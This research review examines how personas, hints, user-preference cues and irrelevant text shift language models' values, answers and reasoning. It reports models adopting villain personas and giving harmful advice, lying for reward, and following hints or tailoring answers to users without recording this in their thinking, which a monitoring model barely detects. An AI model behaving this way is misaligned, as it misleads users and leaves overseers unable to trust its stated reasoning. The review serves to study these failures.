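| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. But when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples refused, while the version with a system prompt recommended turning the public against them. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge changed depth by at most 0.01 and drift by at most 0.06.

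Across the study, models often adopted an identity without changing their values, but no combination showed high value drift without deep adoption. Curie combined deep adoption with almost no drift. This is unsurprising, because the drift measure mostly tracks harmful behaviour and would miss a shift between two harmless sets of values.

The wording of the system prompt affected values more than identity. Four versions that told GPT-4.1 to stay in character gave depths of 0.91 to 0.99 and drifts of 0.56 to 0.66. The sentence "You are Lord Voldemort." alone gave a depth of 0.85 but a drift of only 0.18. Most of the change in values therefore depended on the instruction to answer in character.

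The effects of less dramatic personas also depend on wording. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute at a time, such as a person's tolerance for risk, and measured how much this shifted a model's preference between two answers. They then estimated how post-training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect. When they reworded the prompts, fresh estimates from the new wording predicted the answers better than the original estimates did, even after they rescaled the originals to match the overall strength of the response. This held in all six pairs of base and post-trained models they tested. A persona effect measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the effect with another.

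### Why Claude Haiku 4.5 barely moved

The largest difference in Personascope was between models from different developers. When assigned by a system prompt, the Voldemort persona reached a depth of 0.96 on Llama-3.3-70B but only 0.35 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Biographical examples had almost no effect on Claude.

Berczi and colleagues argue that refusal alone does not explain Claude's results. Claude rarely declined to answer the identity questions, but often answered them as an AI assistant. Its score for identifying itself as Voldemort was 0.43, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1. Its adoption was also shallow with all four system prompts, including the one for Curie, even though there is no obvious safety reason to refuse to play a famous scientist.

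Still, refusing a persona is hard to distinguish from failing to adopt one. A model that answers "I'm an AI assistant" has turned down the role, even if it has answered the question. The depth measure also penalizes some reasonable behaviour. One item is an instruction to step out of any character and say who you are, and a model scores higher if it keeps claiming to be Voldemort. Claude may score low partly because it follows the user's latest instruction. The value drift measure includes refusal, so a model that refuses harmful requests will score low however well it plays the character.

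Other Claude models do accept some assigned identities. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a July 2026 follow-up that also used Personascope, Claude Sonnet 4.6 claimed to be Kimi, a Chinese model, in all ten runs after a one-line system prompt. However, posing as another AI assistant is a much smaller change than becoming Voldemort.

This contrast provides little evidence about reasoning models, because GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B have no thinking phase and Personascope did not compare Claude Haiku 4.5 with its optional thinking on and off. Berczi and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's character and safety training suppresses assigned personas, but comparing finished models can't show whether that training is the cause.

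Most combinations also got only eight samples per test, so a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of about 18 points. That error is too small to explain the gap between Llama and Claude, but it makes small differences unreliable.

The phrasing of the test questions mattered even more. On one item, the model with tag-dependent fine-tuning scored 0.80 with a leading question and zero with an open one. Models with tag-dependent personas also acknowledged playing a role less often, with the rate falling from 0.95 to 0.45. Berczi and colleagues therefore use the open versions for their main results. One reader of the post doubted that a system prompt can match fine-tuning, citing research in which the two differed considerably under adversarial prompts.

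### Building a persona from harmless facts

The method of using examples to induce a persona comes from an earlier post by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They filled the context with biographical facts about Hitler, written as questions and answers. Each fact, such as his birth in Austria near the German border, was harmless by itself. They asked the model five questions about identity, such as its name and birthplace, and five unrelated ones, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They varied the number of facts and asked each question 20 times at each number. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

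Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler about half the time after only six facts. Its alignment score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. The 53 comes from the post's summary; elsewhere the post reports a score of 20 to 30 with 32 facts. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler about 90% of the time, but its alignment score stayed between 70 and 80.

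The change was sudden because each fact adds to the evidence for the same persona. A simple version of the idea is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · k

where p is the probability that the model answers as the persona and k is the number of facts. The starting point a is strongly negative for a model that normally answers as an assistant, and b is the weight of each fact. With a = −4.8 and b = 0.8, three facts give a probability of 8%, six give 50% and nine give 92%. A model could resist because it starts with a much lower a, or because it gives each fact less weight. A single test with 32 examples can't separate these explanations, but a full curve could.

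Berczi and colleagues also showed that arbitrary formatting can control the persona. They mixed tagged facts about Hitler with untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. Llama answered as Hitler when the new question had tags, and mostly as an assistant when it did not. Swapping the tags reversed the result. A robust model should normally ignore such markers, but here the examples had given them a meaning.

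The effect also appeared in Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B, and GPT-OSS was the most resistant. GPT-OSS is a reasoning model, so this fits the idea that reasoning models respond less to prompts. But it differs from Llama in developer, size and training, and the post does not compare any model with thinking on and off. How the models ranked in resistance also depended on the persona. GPT-4.1 was more resistant than Llama to the Hitler persona but far more susceptible to the evil Terminator of the 1984 film. With the Terminator persona, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers about 44% of the time after one example, while Llama reached about 30% after 32 examples.

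The models may simply be inferring which role the user wants, with the facts serving as an implied instruction. When a reader tried the experiment, Llama wrote that the user seemed to be piecing together a profile of someone. The researchers replied that they had seen this too, and that inducing a persona with examples is "largely role-play".

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) supports this reading with tests of Llama 3.3 70B on fifteen historical figures. The model adopted the right identity every time with a system prompt and about half the time with 32 examples. With examples, the rate was 80 to 100% for some famous figures and zero for some obscure ones, presumably because the model could not tell who the facts described. But even when the model fully adopted a persona, its internal representations of which statements were true did not shift.

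### Moral judgments and decisions

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks much less unusual on a test of opinions. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire as each of 100 personas, rating each item from 0 to 5. They defined susceptibility as the standard deviation of a model's average ratings across personas for each question, averaged over all the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.75, so changing the persona typically moved its rating by about three-quarters of a point. The mean for all 15 models was 0.78, and every model scored between 0.66 and 1.04.

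The model that mostly failed to play Voldemort therefore shifted its moral ratings about as much as the others did. A model can give one rating as a character without denying that it is an AI, and most of these personas were presumably less extreme than Voldemort.

Models from different developers differed far more in consistency. When the same persona answered the same question ten times, the two Claude models' ratings had an average standard deviation of about 0.01, compared with 0.3 for Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.

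A persona may change a model's opinions without changing its decisions much. In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) gave 50 personas to four non-reasoning models and had them set priorities for a world-conquest board game, such as whether to attack the strongest player. The priorities varied little between personas when the models set them directly. They matched the personas much better when the models first answered a personality questionnaire in character and a formula turned the answers into priorities. Personas with a talent for strategy played better only when the questionnaire was used. The formula may have exaggerated some of the differences, but the models evidently had information about the personas that they did not use when setting priorities directly.

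Realistic personas may not make a model behave like a particular person either. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that giving models the age, education and other details of a real participant in a psychology study barely improved their predictions of that person's choices. This was true of both base and instruction-tuned models.

### The same persona with and without thinking

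The cleanest test of whether thinking weakens a persona compares the same model with and without thinking. *FURINA* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this for role-play with established characters, whom a model may know from training, and with newly invented ones that exist only in the prompt. A judge compared each reply with one from GPT-4.1. The table shows scores for the English dialogues as a percentage of the maximum.

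| Model | Established characters, thinking off and on | Invented characters, thinking off and on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.5 and 17.0 | 13.4 and 10.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.8 and 32.8 | 12.4 and 21.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4 and 37.6 | 20.9 and 25.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.8 and 42.0 | 31.2 and 30.5 |

Thinking improved the portrayal of established characters in all four models, but of invented ones in only two. With the Chinese dialogues included, it widened the gap between the two kinds of character in seven of eight comparisons. Wu and colleagues suggest that thinking draws more on a model's existing knowledge than on details in the prompt. That would make a reasoning model harder to steer toward an unfamiliar role, though in most cases thinking raised the scores for invented characters at least slightly.

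*Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) tested 17 models on role-play with and without chain-of-thought prompting, and found that the prompting was more likely to lower scores on four of six benchmarks. One reason was that the models drifted into a formal, structured style that did not suit the characters.

Hu and colleagues found that a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate of ordinary models on one set of harmful requests from 53% to 71%, but the R1-distilled models refused nothing under any persona. They blame the distillation data, which contained no safety examples. If they are right, the persona failed because the models had lost the behaviour it was supposed to strengthen, not because of their thinking.

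The July follow-up to Personascope gives some direct evidence that a persona can still affect values when a model thinks. It tested the Chinese model GLM 5.2 in situations where a lie would earn a reward, such as a hiring manager who will only hire candidates who claim to have finished a task. GLM lied in 63 to 69% of cases without a system prompt, and in 22% with the line "You are Claude". Other assistant identities lowered the rate to between 20 and 40%, and a system prompt containing only the date lowered it to 43%, so the name "Claude" was not essential.

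GLM lied slightly less often with reasoning turned on, but the assigned identity still made a difference. Kimi K3, which always reasons, lied about 1% of the time with or without the Claude label. A prompt could hardly lower a rate that close to zero, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that Kimi K3 is insensitive to the label.

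## Do hints and irrelevant text sway reasoning models?

Reasoning models often switch to a wrong answer when the prompt names it. Irrelevant text can also lower a model's accuracy, or shorten its thinking by more than half with little change in its score. Reasoning models are therefore sensitive to at least some changes to their prompts. There is less evidence on whether they are more or less sensitive than other models, because few of the experiments include non-reasoning models.

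### The hint experiment

An experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, asks it again with a hint that points to a different option, and counts how often the model switches to the hinted option. A switch to any other option doesn't count, since the hint gave no reason for it.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether cues in the prompt would sway three early reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. One cue was a statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was, for instance, D. Another was a black square placed beside the right option in every worked example, and then beside a possibly wrong option in the real question. Such cues changed the models' answers about 10–30% of the time, while chance and general prompt sensitivity changed only 1–5% of answers. Chua and Evans chose cues they knew to be effective, so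 an arbitrary hint might have less effect.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond, with six kinds of hint. All six hints for a question pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong option. The middle column below divides Young's count of switches by the 5,976 runs for each hint. The last column gives the share of those switches in which the thinking acknowledged the hint's influence, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

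| Hint | Answers that moved to it | Moves acknowledged in the thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Someone got the answer from the key without authorization | 54% | 79% |
| The automatic grader expects this letter | 47% | 78% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 34% | 54% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 26% | 70% |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 11% | 36% |
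| The wrong option now comes first | 3% | not scored |

(In the text, Young ranks the professor above the grader, but the counts give the opposite order.)

The last row is a control, because putting an option first gives a model no information when it sees only one question. Roughly 3% of answers would therefore have matched the target anyway. The other hints clearly had a larger effect.

Averaged over the six hints, individual models were swayed in 20% to 45% of runs. Higher accuracy didn't make models more resistant. Qwen3.5-27B was swayed most often, although it got 85% of the questions right without hints, while the least accurate model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, was among the four swayed least. The amount of thinking didn't predict resistance either. MiniMax-M2.5, which was swayed least, typically used the fewest thinking tokens (827), and OLMo-3-7B-Think used the most (3,818).

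### Is it a mistake to follow a hint?

A hint is evidence, and a sensible reader would sometimes act on it. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the hinted option 20%. Suppose it also expects the professor to be right 80% of the time, and otherwise to pick each of the three wrong options equally often. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the hinted option against the model's own answer become

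(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.60 × 0.067) ≈ 4

so the model ought to switch. If it had been 97% sure of its own answer and given the hinted option 1%, the odds would be about 1 to 8 and it ought to stay put. The hints in these experiments are false, but the model has no way of knowing that. Whether a switch counts as a failure of robustness depends on whether the user wanted the model to use the hint or to answer from its own knowledge.

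A model's response is easier to call faulty when worthless evidence sways the model as much as good evidence does. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that sources with impossible statistics influenced four models' answers about as much as sources with valid ones, whether thinking was on or off. Sources with a specious methodology had almost no influence, so the models did not simply believe every source.

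### Following a hint without mentioning it

Chua and Evans asked the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders, and it correctly chose the Mississippian. Given a prompt that included a professor's preference for the Hohokam, it sometimes switched to that answer. In one reply, it wrote that the Mississippian seemed to fit best but that it would respect the professor's choice. In another, it simply wrote that the Hohokam built temple mounds.

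Someone who read only the second reply would not suspect a hint. In terms of the formula p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), the hint made a different piece of reasoning z more likely, and that reasoning then led to the wrong answer in the usual way. A cue can do this without appearing in z, because the reasoning need not include any mention of which parts of the prompt shaped it.

Reasoning models mention hints more often than other models. When a professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 and 13% for the best non-reasoning model. But when the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", hardly any model of either type gave this as the reason for changing its answer.

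Acknowledgment rates also depend on the hints and on how acknowledgment is judged. According to Young, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young got 75% for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because the new hints were more explicit. Two ways of scoring the same 10,276 switches gave 70% and 83%. Some unacknowledged switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. If 3% of answers match the hinted answer by chance, chance would account for more than a quarter of the switches after the "earlier conversation" hint, which would help explain why models acknowledged it so seldom.

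Someone who sees only the final answer is less likely to find out about the hint. In a rough keyword search of cases where the model switched its answer, the thinking mentioned the hint about 88% of the time, compared with 29% for the final answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### Preferences in messages, notes and emails

Real prompts seldom include the answer, but they often reveal what the user wants to hear. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, studied such cues in 15 open-weight reasoning models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. They wrote 100 scenarios on contested issues and paired each with evidence that the user leaned one way or the other.

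In one scenario, a user wants to speak at a county meeting about resettling Afghan refugees and asks which arguments to mention. A cue indicated the user's politics, either through a plain summary or through raw material, such as old messages about volunteering with refugees. It appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as one that retrieves emails. Each version of the cue had the same wording in both places. The researchers wrote the tool call themselves, so every model received the cue.

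Answers agreed with the user 58% of the time when the user's message summarized the preference and 43% of the time when a tool returned raw material. The rate was between these two when the user's message contained the raw material or a tool returned the summary.

These percentages can overstate how often the cue changed an answer. Half the cues favoured each side, so a model that ignored them and always argued for the refugees would still match the user half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only the cases in which the same model took no firm position without a cue, but some of it probably remains. When the cue came in the user's message, every model agreed with egalitarian users 35 to 69 points more often than with elitist ones, which suggests that the models' own leanings still mattered.

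The 15-point difference between conditions is better evidence that models use the cue, because a fixed leaning should produce the same rate of agreement wherever the cue appears and however explicit it is. Models also seem to use the cue more when the user states it outright than when the models have to infer it from a tool's output.

The effect is clearer in the refugee scenario, where GPT-OSS-120B wrote a one-sided case for the resettlement grant after a tool returned messages from a user sympathetic to refugees. After conservative messages, it argued the other side, warning about the cost of schools and housing. Both times, the model described the task in its thinking as giving balanced arguments. The user may well have wanted help with their own side of the debate, so tailoring the answer could be good service, but the model's thinking did not include a decision to do so.

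### More thinking changes the record more than the response

Allowing more thinking hardly changed how often the answers agreed with the user. GPT-OSS-120B wrote about six times as much at high effort as at medium, but it agreed with the user about as often.

At higher effort, the model more often wrote in its thinking that it had decided to suit the user. When the user's message included a summary, it did so in 15% of agreeing answers at low effort, 60% at medium and 82% at high. The model may have become more open about its reasons, or the longer thinking may have given the judge more chances to find a suitable phrase. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, showed no such rise, but their effort settings also changed the length of their thinking much less.

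Let F be the share of answers that take the user's side and V the share of those answers whose thinking records the decision to do so. The share that take the user's side without any such record is then

F · (1 − V)

If F is 50%, then 5% goes unrecorded when V is 90%, and 40% when V is 20%. A researcher who only read the thinking would wrongly conclude that sensitivity differed greatly between the two cases.

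For Qwen3.5-9B, V was 87% when a tool returned a summary of the user's profile and 10% when it returned raw emails. In all 15 models, unrecorded agreement was 3 to 21 points higher when the cue came from a tool.

The influence wasn't easy for a second model to detect either. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna score how far each answer catered to the user. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. Including the thinking along with the answer raised the AUROC by at most 0.02 when the cue came from the user, and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool.

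A model's reasoning may not mention a cue that changed its answer, so showing that a cue had no effect requires comparing answers with and without it, or with cues pointing in opposite directions.

### Distractors and familiar framings

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested text that, unlike hints and preferences, has no bearing on the answer. Each prompt began with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", continued with up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or snippets of code, and ended by asking how many fruits there were, to which the correct answer was always two.

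With little or no thinking, models answered nearly all the questions with irrelevant probabilities correctly. As the researchers requested more thinking from Claude Opus 4, its accuracy fell to about 85–90% on these questions and about 80% on those with code. Its reasoning often turned to the simple answer and then back to the distractors. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly steady on the questions with probabilities, but on those with code it rose with longer thinking, though from a lower starting point.

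The study's most dramatic result may not show that longer thinking lowers accuracy. When the researchers let DeepSeek-R1 choose how long to think and ranked its five replies to each question by length, accuracy with five distractors fell from 70% for the shortest replies to 30% for the longest. But a reply may be long because the model has already made a mistake, and the drop disappeared when the researchers set the thinking budget themselves. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell under both methods, which is stronger evidence that the extra thinking caused the drop.

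A familiar framing can also mislead a model. One prompt said that in a room of n people there was a 50.7% chance that at least two shared a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer is one, but models often recognized the birthday paradox and started the complicated calculation that usually goes with it. When the researchers set the amount of thinking, adding irrelevant puzzles tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3, probably because the puzzles made the famous problem harder to recognize. As with the fake riddles discussed earlier, the models were responding to the kind of question it appeared to be.

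The options in a multiple-choice question can also act as distractors. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on what characters in a story believe about one another's beliefs. Removing the options substantially improved the reasoning models' scores but lowered the non-reasoning Qwen3-8B's score from 55.7% to 51.0%. When the options were shown, the reasoning models often tried to justify each one instead of working through the story.

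### Larger tests of irrelevant material

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added three kinds of irrelevant material to eleven tests: random documents, random chat histories, and passages written to resemble the question but not help answer it. All seven reasoning models did worse with every kind. The average score fell most, by 81%, for an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 38% with the passages that resembled the question.

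Those percentages depend a good deal on the choice of average. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can drag down. The small model's score on a customer-service test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and this one result dominates its average. With an ordinary mean of the same eleven scores, the drops are still large, at about 45% for the small model and about 29% for Gemini.

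The drop in accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Plausible but useless passages lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 88% to 83% on competition mathematics, but from 84% to 33% on questions that require combining facts from several documents. In the second task, the model is supposed to rely on the text it is given, so such passages are much harder to dismiss.

The more closely the added text resembled the question, the more the models reasoned and the less accurate they became. They seem to have used the extra reasoning to work out whether the text was relevant. The experiment tested seven models from 2025, with no non-reasoning models for comparison, so it can't show whether reasoning made the loss of accuracy worse.

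### Much less thinking, and sometimes the same answer

Plainly irrelevant text, by contrast, shortens thinking. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, in front of a problem. In another condition, they posed the problem after an unrelated one in the same conversation. The table shows percent accuracy on GPQA Diamond and the drop in average thinking length compared with the problem alone.

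| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after Shakespeare | Cut in thinking after Shakespeare | Accuracy after another problem | Cut in thinking after another problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 82.1 | 44% | 83.8 | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1 | 82.6 | 44% | 78.5 | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.3 | 57.6 | 66% | 72.5 | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 89.6 | 16% | 88.7 | 74% |
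| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6 | 78.0 | 31% | 73.2 | 58% |

Gemini 3 Flash did 74% less thinking after an unrelated problem, down from 12,927 tokens to 3,334, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, or about two questions out of 198. GPT-OSS-120B cut its thinking by a similar proportion after text from Shakespeare, and its accuracy fell by more than 20 points. Judged by accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Flash would seem robust and GPT-OSS-120B very sensitive to the prompt, although both changed how they worked on the problem.

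Difficulty probably explains part of the contrast. On a set of Olympiad mathematics problems, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-120B lost accuracy after Shakespeare mainly on the medium and hard problems. On an easy problem, a model may find the answer early and spend the rest of its thinking confirming it, so it can afford to stop sooner. (Thinking didn't always shrink. On the Olympiad problems, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote slightly more after an unrelated problem than it did without one.)

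On MATH-500, the Shakespeare text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's output more with thinking on. It cut the model's thinking by 53%, from 8,003 tokens to 3,762. With thinking off, it cut the reply by 19%, from 1,664 tokens to 1,348. Among the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, the Think model's thinking shrank by 22%, while the Instruct model's replies grew by 26%. Their accuracy fell by similar amounts, 2.0 points for Think and 1.4 for Instruct.

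### Fewer checks after the first answer

Adding Shakespeare to the prompt shortened Qwen3-32B's thinking on MATH-500, mostly after the model had found its first candidate answer. It reached that answer about 12% sooner, but the thinking afterward shrank by 36%. Once it had stated a final answer, it stopped there 68% of the time, compared with 57% without the added text.

The model may have checked less because its earlier reasoning was different. To rule this out, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning traces, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones under different prompts. This is close to the experiment proposed at the start for separating the two routes from a cue to an answer. The model finished thinking within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46% when it also contained 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare.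 The share of continuations containing "Wait" fell from 11% to 5%.

The model also rated its confidence higher when the irrelevant text was present. Given identical partial reasoning from the problem-only condition, it chose the top confidence level in 62% of cases without Shakespeare's plays in the prompt and 90% with them. The model rarely mentioned the plays in its thinking, and when it did, it dismissed them as irrelevant, so here too the thinking didn't show how much the prompt had changed it.

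Forcing another check recovered some of the lost accuracy. On the Olympiad problems, Gemma 4 31B scored 72.7% normally and 67.0% when Shakespeare's plays came before the problem. When the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of its thinking, it scored 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt and 71.8% with them removed. So besides making checks less common, the irrelevant text made the extra check less effective.

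Shorter thinking can't be the whole reason for the lower scores, though. Rodionov and colleagues trained an Olmo 3 model on examples with irrelevant text until its thinking stayed almost the same length with or without 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare. Adding the Shakespeare still lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 96.1% to 93.8%.

Explicitly asking the models to think more had much less effect than adding the irrelevant text. The researchers told the models to use "absolute maximum" effort, question every assumption and write out every step. On the Olympiad problems without added text, Qwen3.5-27B wrote an average of 28,755 thinking tokens with this instruction and 28,771 without it. Adding the Shakespeare text reduced the average by 43%.

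## Does training on checkable answers make models ignore the prompt's style cues?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program typically checks only the final answer. A solution in a child's voice earns the same reward as one in a professor's if both are right. Oh and colleagues argue that this makes models less sensitive to personas, because training favours whichever styles tend to produce right answers. But their proof covers only models that see personas during training. Ordinary RLVR made their test model only slightly less sensitive to personas, and in other experiments it made models more sensitive to prompt format.

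### How the reward changes the model

According to *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025), RLVR originated in two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. A common way of doing it is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) uses a standard version, which works like this:

1. The model writes several responses to the same problem, for instance eight.
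2. A program scores each response, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the response's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the weights so that the tokens in responses with a positive advantage become more likely, and the tokens in responses with a negative advantage become less likely.

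If two of eight responses are right, the average is 0.25, so each right response is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from the problem.

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If a correct solution opens with "Well, dearie", training makes that opening more likely too, although it didn't help with the arithmetic. Training can therefore change a model's style even when the reward doesn't depend on style.

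Many versions also penalize the model for moving too far from where it started. Training then tries to maximize

J(π) = E[V] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, as a set of probabilities over responses, and π_ref is the starting model. V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and E[V] is its average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much π differs from π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty.

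### From right answers to styles

This problem has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Setting the derivative for each response's probability to zero gives log π*(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + V/β + a constant, and therefore

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(V/β) / Z

where π* is the best possible model, y is a response to the prompt x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.5, e^(1/β) is about 7.4, so each right response becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to the wrong ones. Two right responses keep the same probability relative to each other, whatever their style.

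Oh and colleagues then divide a response into a style s, which covers tone, vocabulary, formatting and staying in character, and the reasoning z. They assume that a persona changes how likely each style is but has no further effect on the reasoning once the style is fixed. The probability of a style after training is then

π*(s | c) ∝ π_ref(s | c) · [1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · μ(s, x)]

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The context c is the problem x, with or without a persona, and μ(s, x) is the starting model's chance of solving problem x in style s. The term in square brackets is larger for styles that lead to more right answers.

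Suppose a kindergartener persona makes the starting model write in a childish style 70% of the time and a textbook style 30% of the time. Its answers are right 10% of the time in the childish style and 80% of the time in the textbook style. With β = 0.5, the bracketed term is about 1.6 for the childish style and 6.1 for the textbook style. After training, the childish style's share falls from 70% to 38%, and overall accuracy rises from 31% to 77%. The persona now has less influence on the style, even though the reward did not penalize childish writing.

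If both styles were equally likely to give the right answer, their shares would not change. The theory therefore predicts that a model will come to ignore only the style cues that lead it to make mistakes.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the division between style and reasoning is a simplification. One of their test personas, "dumb and lazy", calls for less effort as well as a different tone.

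### What the proof covers

The formula for accuracy doesn't need that division. If a persona gives the starting model accuracy μ on a problem, its accuracy after training is

α = e^(1/β)μ / (e^(1/β)μ + 1 − μ)

With β = 0.5, a persona with 20% accuracy rises to about 65%, and one with 50% accuracy rises to about 88%. The persona stability score (PSS), the lowest accuracy divided by the highest, rises from 0.40 to 0.74. As β approaches zero, accuracy approaches 100% under every persona under which the starting model had any chance of being right, and PSS approaches 1.

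This gain in stability is really a ceiling effect. Rearranging the formula gives

α / (1 − α) = e^(1/β) · μ / (1 − μ)

so training multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same number under every persona. In the example, the odds under the better persona are four times those under the worse one, both before and after training. The error rates actually move further apart in relative terms. They go from 80% and 50% to 35% and 12%, so the worse persona now produces almost three times as many errors as the better one, up from 1.6 times as many.

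The proof also concerns one problem at a time, and PSS over a whole test can fall even when the formula holds for every problem. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of two problems under one persona, while under another it always solves the first problem and never solves the second. Both personas average 50%, so PSS is 1. After training with β = 0.5, the average rises to 88% under the first persona but stays at 50% under the second, so PSS drops to 0.57.

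Most importantly, Oh and colleagues prove the result for training in which the prompts include personas. In standard RLVR, the prompt contains only the problem, so the formula describes how the model should respond to the problem alone, not what the same weights will do when a user adds "You are a kindergartener". Oh and colleagues acknowledge that a persona may push a model toward styles that its training never adjusted for.

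Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* that two models can earn the same reward on every training prompt and still behave differently on a prompt format that was missing from training. The reward alone can't favour the model that adapts to the new format, so only testing can show whether standard RLVR makes a model more robust to new prompts.

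### Comparing released models

Oh and colleagues first tested for the effect in twelve released models, running each model five times with each of sixteen personas. The table shows each model's typical accuracy on MATH-500 and its PSS on MATH-500 and AIME 2024.

| Model | Typical accuracy, MATH-500 | PSS, MATH-500 | PSS, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 46% | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69% | 0.97 | 0.53 |
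| Qwen3-4B | 79% | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 21% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67% | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79% | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84% | 0.92 | 0.58 |

The Qwen3 models respond least to the prompt's style cues. Oh and colleagues link this to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Qwen used and Meta did not use for these Llama models. Google trained Gemma 3 with a mix of rewards, some of which came from checking answers.

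Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain Qwen's lead. Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3 4B are about equally accurate on MATH-500, but Qwen3-1.7B scores 0.97 and Gemma 3 4B scores 0.70. Qwen3-0.6B is also much steadier than Llama 3.1 8B, though their accuracy is similar.

But RLVR doesn't explain it well either. Of the five Qwen3 models, only the 32B went through RLVR. Qwen trained the smaller ones to imitate larger models, with no reinforcement learning afterward, and three of them are about as steady as the 32B on MATH-500. That steadiness may be an effect of RLVR passed on from the larger models, but it could equally come from anything else those models had learned. The three families also differ in their training data and in every other stage of training.

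Model size also matters. PSS rises steeply with size in the Llama and Gemma families, and *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) cites earlier work that links both larger models and supervised fine-tuning to lower prompt sensitivity. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no RLVR, scored slightly higher than Qwen3-32B on AIME. The gap is weak evidence because the test has only 30 problems, but it hardly supports the theory.

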